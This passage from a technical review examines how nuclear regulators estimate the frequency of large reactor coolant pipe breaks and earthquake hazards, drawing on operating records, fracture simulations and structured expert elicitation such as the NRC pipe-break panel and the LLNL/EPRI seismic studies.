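|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | undefined | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gamma, α = ½ (pessimistic) | 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gamma, α = ½ (older estimate) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gamma, α = ½ (expert panel) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lognormal, median 10⁻⁷, error factor 1,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

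The clean record gives the pessimist reason to lower their estimate but gives the optimists almost no reason to change theirs. Such a record would be 98% likely if the true frequency were 10⁻⁶ and practically certain if it were 10⁻¹², so it does not help anyone choose between the two.

A clean record helps most in the last row. The mean falls about three-hundredfold, because nearly all of it came from high frequencies that 20,000 clean years make very improbable. The median falls only from 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Analysts can thus base the cut-off for the upper tail on the record, where they would otherwise have to choose it themselves.

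Both numbers in the calculation can be disputed. The 20,000 reactor-years include 1,668 from the United Kingdom, nearly all from gas-cooled reactors, which have no large water-filled coolant pipes to break. An international database of pipe failures covers 12,505 reactor-years, and using that figure raises the classical bound to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The count of zero also depends on which events analysts include. In 1986 an 18-inch feedwater pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers, and in 2004 a 22-inch pipe burst at Mihama in Japan and killed five. Corrosion had thinned the pipe wall from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch at Surry, and from 10 millimetres to 1.4 at Mihama. Weaver and colleagues leave both out because the pipes were carbon steel and belonged to the secondary system, which carries water and steam to and from the turbines. Reactor coolant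 runs through tougher, more corrosion-resistant alloys. Excluding the two bursts is reasonable, but the reason comes from the study of metals. Including them would raise the Jeffreys mean fivefold, to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

### The Idaho case for dropping the guillotine break

Weaver and colleagues recommend that the NRC stop treating the complete break as a design basis event, which a plant must withstand under conservative rules. They want a general rule instead of the plant-by-plant exemptions the NRC had proposed. Regulators would then handle the break like other events rarer than 10⁻⁶ a year. The operating record alone could not justify this, because by the rule of three it would take three million reactor-years without a complete break to show a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year.

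Most of the further evidence concerns how steel fails. The alloys in coolant pipes are ductile, so they stretch and tear before they snap. Stress corrosion cracks grow where the metal is under tension in hot water, and in the stainless steel of pressurized-water reactors they advance by 0.03 to 0.3 millimetres a year. A crack should leak through the wall at one point long before it has spread around the pipe, which engineers call leak-before-break. Plants must generally be able to detect a leak of about one gallon a minute, and modern equipment can detect a tenth of that or less. Operators then have time to shut down and repair the pipe. Even if nobody notices the leak, Weaver and colleagues expect the crack to open gradually, like a fish's mouth, and to release water more slowly than a clean break would.

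The NRC already accepts leak-before-break for the main coolant loops of almost all US pressurized-water reactors, and has let their owners do without some of the hardware that restrains a broken pipe. It has not done so for the main pipes of boiling-water reactors, because of stress corrosion along the grain boundaries of the steel. In late 2021 the French operator EDF began to find stress corrosion cracks in safety-related pipes, eventually at six or more pressurized-water reactors. Inspectors found the cracks before any pipe failed, which is good evidence for inspection, but the case also shows that a fleet can run for years before anyone notices a widespread problem.

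Weaver and colleagues concede several gaps and regard long-term ageing as the most significant, especially if plants run for more than eighty years. Fracture models usually treat corrosion, fatigue and thermal ageing separately, and researchers know little about how they interact. The records come mostly from an older generation of reactors with well-developed maintenance programmes, so they may not apply to new designs or to plants with weaker maintenance. Earthquake risk also varies greatly from site to site.

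### Extending the record with cracks and leaks

No large coolant pipe has broken, but hundreds have cracked. Analysts can use these precursors, lesser events that might have led to a break, by splitting the estimate in two:

frequency of breaks = frequency of precursors × probability that a precursor becomes a break

The older estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ came from multiplying an observed leak rate by a break probability that falls as pipes get wider. Sallaberry and colleagues had far more data. Their worldwide count for 1970 to 2024 covers the pipes that hold reactor coolant under pressure:

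| Pipe diameter | Degraded but not leaking | Leaking | Large failure (100 gallons a minute or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6 inches | 367 | 854 | 24 |
| 6 to 10 inches | 213 | 19 | 0 |
| 10 to 22 inches | 706 | 73 | 0 |
| over 22 inches | 395 | 16 | 0 |

All 24 large failures were in small pipes. In the widest pipes, none of 411 precursors became a large failure, so by the rule of three the probability that a precursor becomes one is below about 0.7%. But for the largest break in the pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurized-water reactor, Sallaberry and colleagues used a median probability of about one in 800,000, nearly 6,000 times lower than that bound.

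The difference comes from expert judgment. The new estimates start from the break frequencies that the expert panel estimated in 2004. Dividing these by the precursor frequency known at the time gives the probability that a precursor leads to a break. The calculation assumes that this probability still holds and multiplies it by a precursor frequency updated with twenty more years of data. For the three largest categories of break, the new estimates are at least ten times lower than the panel's. This is useful evidence that better water chemistry and more inspection have made cracks less common. It can't confirm the panel's view of how often a crack becomes a break, because the calculation assumes that view.

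The method also relies on people continuing to find and repair cracks. Operators repaired most of the 411 precursors before they could get worse, so the count would be a poor guide to a plant that neglected inspection or repair.

Some pipes also fail without a useful warning. The NRC noted in 2004 that hydrogen explosions had burst pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany with no leak beforehand, and that corrosion can thin a pipe wall until it ruptures, as happened at Surry. Past precursors also don't reveal a slow form of corrosion that has not yet caused its first crack.

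### Extending it with simulated pipes

When few or no pipes have broken, fracture models can estimate the frequency of breaks from physics. The NRC and the electricity industry's research institute developed a computer code called xLPR, short for Extremely Low Probability of Rupture. It draws random values for the strength of the metal, the loads and the stresses left by welding, then simulates a crack forming and growing month by month. Sallaberry and colleagues counted a simulation as an accident only if the pipe lost 100 gallons a minute before operators would have detected a leak of one gallon a minute.

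They ran 5,000 simulations of the weld between the reactor vessel and the hot-water pipe. The code gave every simulated weld a crack, although only 1.7% of such welds would develop one in 80 years, so the runs represented about 286,000 weld histories. None ended in an accident. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year at 25 years of operation, about 350 times lower than the bound that the world's operating record gives for a whole reactor. When the team used a milder estimate of the welding stress, cracks started less often, so the same 5,000 runs represented 1.5 million histories and the bound fell to 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year. More computer time would lower it further. But these bounds limit how often the model produces a break, and they apply to real pipes only to the extent that the model is accurate.

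Small changes in the inputs can change the estimate a great deal. For a 28-inch pipe in a boiling-water reactor, the team calculated the chance of at least a small break if nobody looked for leaks or cracks. The chance stayed below 40% over 80 years for a pipe with an unrepaired weld, but every simulated pipe with a repaired weld and a crack in the metal beside it broke within about 15 years. Including leak detection in the simulation prevented almost all of these breaks. The very low frequencies in this literature therefore depend on the people and instruments monitoring the pipe as well as on the pipe itself.

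The NRC argued in 2004 that a model should reproduce the first 20 or 30 years of experience before anyone trusts its prediction for 60 years. The newer code does fairly well on cracks and small leaks, predicting a high probability of them in conditions where plants have found them. Analysts can't check its predictions of large breaks because they have no large breaks to compare them with. Older codes had a more basic gap. According to Weaver and colleagues, fracture calculations from before 1989 did not include stress corrosion, which caused a leak in 2000 in one of the main coolant welds at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina.

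### How much the count contributes

Without the physics, the operating record does not adequately support the Idaho recommendation, because the 95% upper bound it gives is 150 times the 10⁻⁶ threshold. If an analyst's models give a mean of 10⁻⁶, with α = ½, adding 20,000 reactor-years without a complete break lowers that mean by only 4%. The record does help guard against a gross error in the models, because if complete breaks happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, about twenty should have occurred worldwide.

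The physical evidence covers breaks from crack growth and breaks from earthquakes, and the crack-growth evidence is better developed but matters less. Weaver and colleagues cite calculations that put complete breaks from crack growth at 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³ a year. For breaks caused by earthquakes, which can bring down the supports of heavy equipment and tear the pipes attached to it, they cite 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ a year under conservative assumptions. The earthquake figure is at least 100,000 times larger, so it accounts for nearly all of the total. Even if the crack-growth calculations were too low by a factor of a thousand, the total would hardly change.

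Weaver and colleagues think the earthquake figure is too high and want analysts to recalculate it. They point out that shaking exceeded the design level at the North Anna plant in Virginia in 2011, and parts of it at Fukushima the same year, without any sign that it broke a main coolant pipe. However, nobody could fully inspect the three Fukushima reactors that melted down. These cases are reassuring, but they are few and do not show what stronger shaking would do. The top of the cited range is also at the 10⁻⁶ threshold. A rule that covered every plant would need the earthquake estimate to hold at the most exposed site as well as the average one.

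## Asking experts for a frequency: the pipe-break panel

The operating record and fracture models were not enough to determine how often large coolant pipes break, so in 2003 the NRC brought together specialists to weigh both kinds of evidence and estimate the frequencies. The agency was considering whether to relax the rule that emergency cooling must cope with a complete break of the largest pipe. It therefore needed separate figures for breaks of different sizes, but its older estimates grouped together all breaks wider than six inches. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes the procedure and its results.

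The panel estimated how often reactor water would escape faster than each of six rates, ranging from 100 to 500,000 gallons a minute. The estimates include leaks from steam generator tubes, pump and valve bodies and the reactor vessel, as well as from pipes. They are averages across the US fleet and assume that plants follow the regulations. The NRC left out earthquakes because their effects vary from plant to plant and many panelists had no expertise in them. Earthquakes account for nearly all of the total in the calculations that Weaver and colleagues later cited.

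### Preparing the panel and the questions

The NRC first tested the method on its own staff to find faults in the questions. Staff members filled in a questionnaire by adjusting the older frequency estimates. Without an interviewer, they had trouble understanding some of the questions. The older estimates were a poor starting point because they were not broken down by material or type of damage. Many participants also found it too hard to project 35 years ahead in one step. For the real panel, the NRC added interviews, built new starting points and split the future into two periods.

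The NRC collected 55 names, approached 25 people and chose twelve, aiming to keep the assumptions of any one employer or discipline from dominating. The twelve came from reactor vendors, a plant operator, consulting firms, national laboratories and European regulatory bodies, and their specialties included fracture mechanics, pipe fabrication and inspection. All had at least 25 years' experience in commercial nuclear power, so the selection gave less protection against assumptions that the whole profession shares.

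At the first meeting, the NRC warned the panelists about common errors of judgment, such as going along with the group, giving a recent accident too much weight and staying too close to a starting number. The panelists and some of the organisers then practised on questions with known answers about the health of American men. For each question they gave a middle value, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They also gave a low value and a high value, and thought there was a 5% chance that the truth lay below the low one and a 5% chance that it lay above the high one. If they had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 90% of the ranges between the low and high values would have contained the true answer.

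| Question | Ranges containing the true answer |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six chronic conditions in men aged 65 or over | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratio of those rates, ages 45–64 to 65 or over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratio of those rates, under 45 to ages 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

The participants were overconfident, most clearly about the rates of illness. The NRC took the better results on the last two questions as support for its plan to ask about ratios of frequencies. This evidence is weak because the best result came on a question that did not ask for a ratio, and each person's six answers about illness were probably not independent.

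An expert estimating the frequency of a large break may think of one familiar kind of crack and forget the others. To prevent this, the panel divided the cooling system into pipes and components, and listed the materials, dimensions, loads, types of damage and maintenance that matter for each. Panelists could estimate the frequency for a pipe system as a whole or build it up from particular combinations of these factors, such as stress corrosion in a stainless steel weld. A few did both and revised their answers until the two estimates agreed.

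### Starting from a base case

The panel also defined five base cases in detail as starting points, including the 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurized-water reactor. Four panelists each calculated frequencies for these cases, two from operating records and two from fracture models. William Galyean, of the national laboratory in Idaho, began with zero breaks in 2,647 US reactor-years and added half an event, as the Jeffreys prior does, to get 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for breaks of any size. He divided this among the pipes according to their share of past cracks and leaks, and assumed that each step up in size makes a break about three times rarer. The other panelists questioned the four about their methods, and each panelist could choose which results to use. Those who used the base cases generally preferred the results from operating records.

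The questionnaire then asked panelists only for comparisons with a base case. In one of the NRC's examples, the base case is a release caused by stress corrosion in the main hot-water pipe, and a panelist compares it with releases from the pipes that remove leftover heat after shutdown. The panelist judges a release above 100 gallons a minute to be 100 times as likely from the heat-removal pipes as in the base case, but a release above 100,000 gallons a minute to be only five times as likely. If the base case gave a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year for the larger release, the panelist's estimate for the heat-removal pipes would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

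The NRC reasoned that specialists know how materials and loads compare but have little data for judging an absolute frequency. That seems right, but the base case still requires an absolute frequency, and an error there carries into every answer that uses it.

Panelists gave low, middle and high values for each ratio, so that nobody could present a guess as a firm number. Analysts treated the three values as the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution. To multiply a base frequency by a ratio, they multiplied the medians and combined the uncertainties, assuming that the two errors were independent. When the distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the rule is:

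ln(combined error factor) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)²]

Two error factors of 10 give a combined factor of 26. Multiplying the two factors would give 100, which overstates the uncertainty because both errors are unlikely to be extreme at once.

To calculate means, the NRC also had to decide how much of each distribution's upper tail to include. Some panelists gave high values 1,000 times their middle values, which would make the mean of a full lognormal distribution about 6,700 times its median. The NRC cut off each distribution at the 99.9th percentile, which lowers such a mean about fivefold. A cutoff at the 95th percentile would have lowered it by a further factor of 15. The analysts chose the cutoff themselves because the panelists had given no information beyond the 95th percentile.

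### Private sessions and revision

Panelists spent one to four months preparing their answers. Each then spent a day alone with the NRC's team, so that colleagues could not influence the numbers. The team checked each number against the panelist's reasons for it and often found conflicts, which panelists had another one to four months to resolve. They could skip questions outside their expertise, and several answered for only one type of reactor. If a panelist left out a low or high value, the team estimated it from the panelist's other answers and asked the panelist to approve it.

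The NRC then presented the preliminary results to the whole panel, along with the reasons for unusual answers. Panelists could learn about a type of damage they had overlooked without having to agree on a number. Only a few revised their estimates. The NRC also had a statistician and a decision analyst review the analysis. The statistician, Corwin Atwood, found errors in the calculation, which the NRC corrected before publishing the final figures.

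### The panel's estimates

The table gives the group's estimates, corrected for overconfidence, for the fleet as it was then, with an average age of 25 years. The NRC combined the panelists' results by taking geometric means, and other ways of averaging give much higher figures.

| Release, gallons per minute | Equivalent opening | Median per year | Mean per year | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
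| **Boiling-water reactors** | | | | |
| Small: over 100 | ½ inch | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Medium: over 1,500 | 1⅞ inches | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Largest: over 500,000 | 41 inches | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Pressurized-water reactors** | | | | |
| Small: over 100 | ½ inch | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| Medium: over 1,500 | 1⅝ inches | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
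| Largest: over 500,000 | 31 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

About half of the small-break frequency for pressurized-water reactors comes from steam generator tubes, which have burst often enough for analysts to count the failures. The small-break estimates were within about a factor of two of the rates recorded at plants. Boiling-water reactors have no pipe large enough to release 500,000 gallons a minute, so a break in the largest category would have to be a rupture of the reactor vessel. For releases above 100,000 gallons a minute, which their pipes could cause, the mean frequency is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

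Uncertainty about the frequency grows with the size of the break. In pressurized-water reactors, the 95th percentile is six times the median for a small break and nearly seventy times the median for the largest.

### Agreement on causes, disagreement on numbers

The panelists largely agreed on what causes breaks. Almost all named welds as likely failure points, and many thought the number of cracks and leaks a type of damage had caused was a good guide to how dangerous it was. Most also thought a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large one was to develop a hole of the same size. They expected changes in safety culture to have little effect on the average break frequency across the fleet, but several thought a poor safety culture could raise the frequency at a single plant tenfold or more. They often mentioned Davis-Besse in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten into the top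 of the reactor vessel.

The panelists' estimates were much further apart. For small breaks in boiling-water reactors, the highest individual median was 30 times the lowest. For openings of about seven inches or more, it was over 1,700 times the lowest. Much of that gap came from one panelist, who judged stress corrosion nearly as likely to cause a break of that size as to cause a small one. More evidence about how cracks grow could narrow this disagreement.

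For the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, the panelists' median frequency estimates differed by a factor of about ten million. One panelist's 95th percentile was below everyone else's 5th, while another's median was above the 95th percentiles of the rest. Without these two, the medians differed by a factor of 100. The NRC attributed the differences mainly to the difficulty of putting numbers on very rare events, since the panelists mostly agreed about the causes.

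The agency also used the scatter among the panelists to calculate a 95% confidence interval around each group estimate:

group estimate × exp(± t × s / √n)

Here n is the number of panelists, s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their estimates, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and is about 2.3 for nine panelists. For the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, the interval around the median of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ runs from about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, a span of roughly three orders of magnitude.

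This interval can be trusted to contain the true frequency only if the panelists' errors were independent and scattered evenly around the truth. The NRC assumed that the panel had no shared bias, and cited research in which the middle of a group's guesses on almanac questions came surprisingly close to the right answer. That comparison is doubtful because people answering such questions probably make different mistakes, whereas the pipe specialists knew much of the same research and many of them started from the same base cases. If those base cases were a hundred times too low, adding more panelists would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

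### Widening the narrowest ranges

Researchers have found that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the truth only 30% to 70% of the time. The NRC tried several corrections for this overconfidence. The most severe treated every 90% range as a 50% range. For a lognormal distribution, this raises the error factor to the power of 2.44, so an error factor of 10 becomes 275 and one of 100 becomes about 75,000.

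The results were implausible. For breaks of three inches or more in pressurized-water reactors, the mean frequencies from six of the nine panelists would have been above 10⁻³ a year, and three of those six would have been above 10⁻². The NRC's older estimate had drawn on nearly 3,400 reactor-years of experience with such reactors. At 10⁻² a year, about 34 breaks of that size should have occurred in that time, but none had.

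The NRC therefore widened only the narrower ranges. For each reactor type, break size and period, it calculated the geometric mean of the panelists' error factors, raised any smaller factor to that value and left the larger ones alone. It did this separately for the upper and lower halves of each range. For the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, the mean upper error factor was 33, so a factor of 10 would rise to 33 and a factor of 200 would stay the same. The agency reasoned that panelists with wide ranges might already have allowed for overconfidence after the training. The correction left the medians unchanged and at most roughly doubled the group's means and 95th percentiles.

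The correction is reasonable but mild, and it compares the panelists only with each other. If all of them were overconfident, widening the narrowest ranges to the average would leave much of the error. A panelist may also give a narrow range because they know more than the others. To tell knowledge from overconfidence, the NRC would have had to test the panelists on questions about pipes.

### Cooke's classical model

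Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out a test of this kind in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his method, known as the classical model, analysts ask each expert about a number of quantities from the expert's own field, often ten or more. The analysts know the true values, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert will find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in these intervals. Cooke measures the departure from these shares as

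D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ are the expected shares and sᵢ the observed ones. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, analysts find it by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two hypothetical experts who answer ten questions:

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score | Score with twice as many questions, same shares |
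|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Six of B's ten ranges contain the true answer, about the same share as in the NRC's exercise on rates of illness. A scores about seven times as high as B with ten questions and about 65 times as high with twenty.

Calibration alone does little to discourage very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Calibration scores usually differ far more between experts than information scores do, so calibration largely determines the weights.

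The evidence for the method is fairly good. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. The true values of the quantities a study sets out to estimate seldom become known, so they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies because they produced much more concentrated distributions, although these were somewhat less well calibrated.

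In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen had earlier found an advantage for the method in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He left out one question at a time and predicted its answer using expert weights calculated from the others. Cooke objected that leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, which biases the comparison against his method.

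Another objection is that the method assumes experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. Nobody can test them on an event that happens once in a hundred million years, because the answer wouldn't be known. Luck also has a large effect on the scores when there are few questions. Finally, the weights can give one or two experts control of the result, which makes it harder to defend to the rest of the panel.

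The NRC could still have partly tested the pipe-break panel by asking its members how many cracks and leaks inspectors would find in large coolant pipes over the next year or two. Sallaberry and colleagues later compiled counts of this kind, but they cover too long a period to have helped by 2008. The members' scores would have given the NRC a better basis for deciding whose ranges to widen, although they could not have shown who was right about how often a crack becomes a break.

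### The 2024 guidance and the updated frequencies

The NRC still has no settled method for weighting experts. In 2011 the Commission told its staff to write guidance to make the agency's use of expert judgment more consistent. The staff tested a draft in three risk-assessment projects and published the final version as *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). The guidance leaves advice on weighting experts to future work and gives no mathematical methods for combining their distributions.

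The recommended process has ten steps and draws mainly on one developed for earthquake studies. Many of the steps resemble those in the pipe-break exercise, including a shared dataset, training, a pilot and peer review. But the pipe-break panelists gave their numbers in private, whereas the NRC now wants experts to challenge and defend their judgments in moderated workshops. This may expose weak reasoning that an interviewer would miss, but it also makes group pressure harder to control.

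The aim has also changed. The pipe-break team looked for a group estimate near the middle of the panelists' answers. Under the newer guidance, the result should represent the range of views across the technical community, including people outside the panel. Analysts following it would have to ask how many other specialists shared the outlying views about the largest break before deciding how much influence to give those views.

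The guidance also warns that judgment should not replace evidence that people could obtain. For pipe breaks, some of that evidence now exists from twenty more years of reactor operation. The NRC commissioned the update from Sallaberry and colleagues because it was considering a proposal to allow more highly enriched fuel and wanted to know whether the panel's frequencies were still valid.

The update cut the figures for the three largest categories at least tenfold, whereas the panel had expected break frequencies in pressurized-water reactors to rise. The panel thought the mean frequency of the largest break would rise from 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ by the time the reactors averaged 40 years old, partly because new kinds of damage might appear.

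The fracture simulations in the update, unlike the lower figures, do not depend on the panel's judgment of how often a crack becomes a break. Sallaberry and colleagues reran three of the panel's five base cases with the newer computer code, and the results were within or below the range the four panelists had calculated. In the ten-inch pipe that connects the main coolant loop to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, a few simulated welds failed despite leak detection. The first small break came after about 35 years, and medium and large breaks after about 75.

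Sallaberry and colleagues found no reason in the newer models or data to raise the panel's frequencies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than an unconnected team's would be, because one of the five authors, Bengt Lydell, had calculated a set of base cases for the panel, and the other four worked for a firm that had employed another of its members.

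## When two seismic studies disagreed, and the procedure that followed

The pipe-break panel left out earthquakes. In the 1980s two groups estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and at some sites their mean estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more. The dispute changed how the NRC collects expert judgments about earthquakes.

In 1886 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Charleston, South Carolina. The US Geological Survey reconsidered whether such an earthquake could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and in 1982 it advised the NRC to assess the likelihood. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes what followed. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 operating sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that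 the industry carry out an independent study, and a group of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that covered 56 of the sites.

### How the two groups calculated the hazard

Both groups used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Analysts divide a region into source zones and estimate how many earthquakes of each magnitude each zone has per year. They then use a ground-motion model to find the probability that an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance will shake the site harder than a chosen level. The frequency of shaking above that level is the sum, over all magnitudes and distances, of

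(earthquakes per year) × (probability that such an earthquake exceeds the level at the site)

Repeating the sum for many levels gives a hazard curve, a graph of how often per year shaking exceeds each level. Analysts often measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking above about 0.2g can cause damage.

Livermore individually questioned eleven experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion. Its computer program combined each source expert's input with each ground-motion expert's. EPRI put its source experts into six teams, each with at least one geologist, one seismologist and one geophysicist, and required each team to agree on a single set of interpretations. *Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas* (McGuire, 1994) says the teams met in seven two-day workshops and still disagreed widely with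 one another. One team drew a few broad source zones in the Southeast, while another drew many detailed alternatives. For ground motion, EPRI's analysts held a workshop and chose three models.

### Similar medians, very different means

The two groups ranked the sites in much the same order, according to a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher. *Imperfect science*, a 1997 article in the geophysics journal *Eos*, reports that the medians generally agreed but the means differed at several sites by a factor of 100 or more.

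The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear facilities, compared the two studies' results for shaking of 0.2g. In its *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992), Livermore's median was typically 1.67 times EPRI's. Its *Approach Selected* (1992) gives typical ratios of the 85th percentile to the median, shown in the first column below. The other columns follow from these ratios if the distributions are lognormal. Expert 5 was one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts.

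| Study | 85th percentile divided by median | Error factor | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Livermore without expert 5 | 7.2 | 23 | 6 |
| Livermore with expert 5 | 11.2 | 46 | 15 |

With these figures, a 1.67-fold difference in medians becomes a twelvefold difference in means. With the same medians and EPRI's usual spread, a Livermore error factor of about 165 at a site would have made the means differ a hundredfold. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about how uncertain to be than about the most likely frequency.

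### Where the difference came from

In 1987 Livermore found three technical causes of the disagreement. The groups counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore corrected for the soil beneath the plants, which can amplify shaking. A region typically has about ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 4 as above magnitude 5, so a lower minimum raises the calculated frequency of shaking, although most of the added earthquakes are too brief to damage a well-built plant. The National Research Council's panel observed that these causes explained why the numerical results differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

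Expert 5 had a large effect on the upper part of Livermore's distribution, especially at rock sites. If five experts have equal weight and one always gives the highest values, that expert alone supplies the top fifth of the combined distribution, including the 85th percentile. Without expert 5, the typical ratio of Livermore's median to EPRI's fell from 1.67 to 1.06, and from 1.75 to 1.02 at rock sites.

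The Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) records two objections to expert 5's model. Critics questioned its assumptions and methods for adapting western US data to the East, and they doubted that it fitted eastern recordings as well as the other experts' models did. These objections are good reasons to examine the model closely, but the data could not settle them because few eastern recordings came from large earthquakes near the instruments. The working group also suspected that EPRI, which used only three models, had understated the uncertainty about ground motion, a possible error that removing expert 5 would not correct.

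Livermore had also asked its source experts for their uncertainty in an unsuitable form. Seismologists describe the number of earthquakes N at or above magnitude m with the Gutenberg-Richter relationship:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

Livermore asked each expert to estimate a and b, and the uncertainty in each. But a and b are linked, because both have to fit the same earthquake record. The next table shows a hypothetical zone with one earthquake above magnitude 4 every ten years.

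| a | b | Earthquakes above magnitude 4 per year | Above magnitude 7 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.0025 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first three rows fit the record. The last two contradict it because they pair a high or low value of a with the wrong b. The fourth row, for example, implies forty times as many moderate earthquakes as people have observed. A computer that draws a and b separately will produce such combinations. The average of the last four rows for magnitude 7 is 4 × 10⁻³ a year, about twenty times the average of the two that fit. An expert could give sensible ranges for both a and b and still end up with a mean they would have rejected immediately.

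### Asking the Livermore experts again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, this time in interviews instead of by questionnaire. The interviewers explained what had gone wrong and gave each source expert graphs comparing the earthquake record with the rates implied by that expert's earlier answers. The experts could use recordings from the previous 30 to 40 years for small earthquakes and about 300 years of historical accounts for large ones. The interviewers then asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, with bounds. The first magnitude was 3.75, and the second was three-quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest magnitude the expert thought likely. If that largest magnitude was 7, the second would be about 6.2.

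The ground-motion experts met to review recent research and then estimated the shaking for particular cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake ten kilometres away. Expert 5 changed models, according to the Department of Energy (1992).

Sobel reports that every source expert's uncertainty shrank considerably, while their preferred values hardly changed. The mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new source estimates alone lowered it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates lowered it by as much as a factor of 10 at some sites and not at all at others.

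The source result is strong evidence that the form of the questions had inflated Livermore's means, because the same experts changed their ranges but not their central estimates. The ground-motion result is harder to interpret, since those experts had new research as well as new questions. No earthquake had tested either set of answers, and all of the experts knew that Livermore thought its earlier uncertainties were too large, which may have encouraged them to give narrower ranges.

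The National Research Council's panel thought the new elicitation had found the underlying cause of the disagreement and reduced the differences to small factors. But a later Livermore comparison, *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP*, describes the remaining differences from EPRI as substantial, and Sobel found the largest differences at soil sites and sites with few earthquakes.

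### What regulators did with two answers

Some decisions needed only the ranking of sites, so they could be made even though nobody could say which group's mean was right. The NRC was having plant owners look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes and other external events, and it could ask for the most thorough examinations at the sites that both groups considered most hazardous.

The Department of Energy needed specific levels of shaking to design against. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell, 1991) advised using the medians because they were the most stable results. The department took the median curves from both studies, leaving out expert 5, and multiplied the result by 1.65 or 1.8, depending on the type of facility, to allow for the gap between median and mean. This was a practical compromise, but it replaced the site-by-site estimate of uncertainty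 with a fixed allowance, so a site where specialists knew unusually little received no extra margin.

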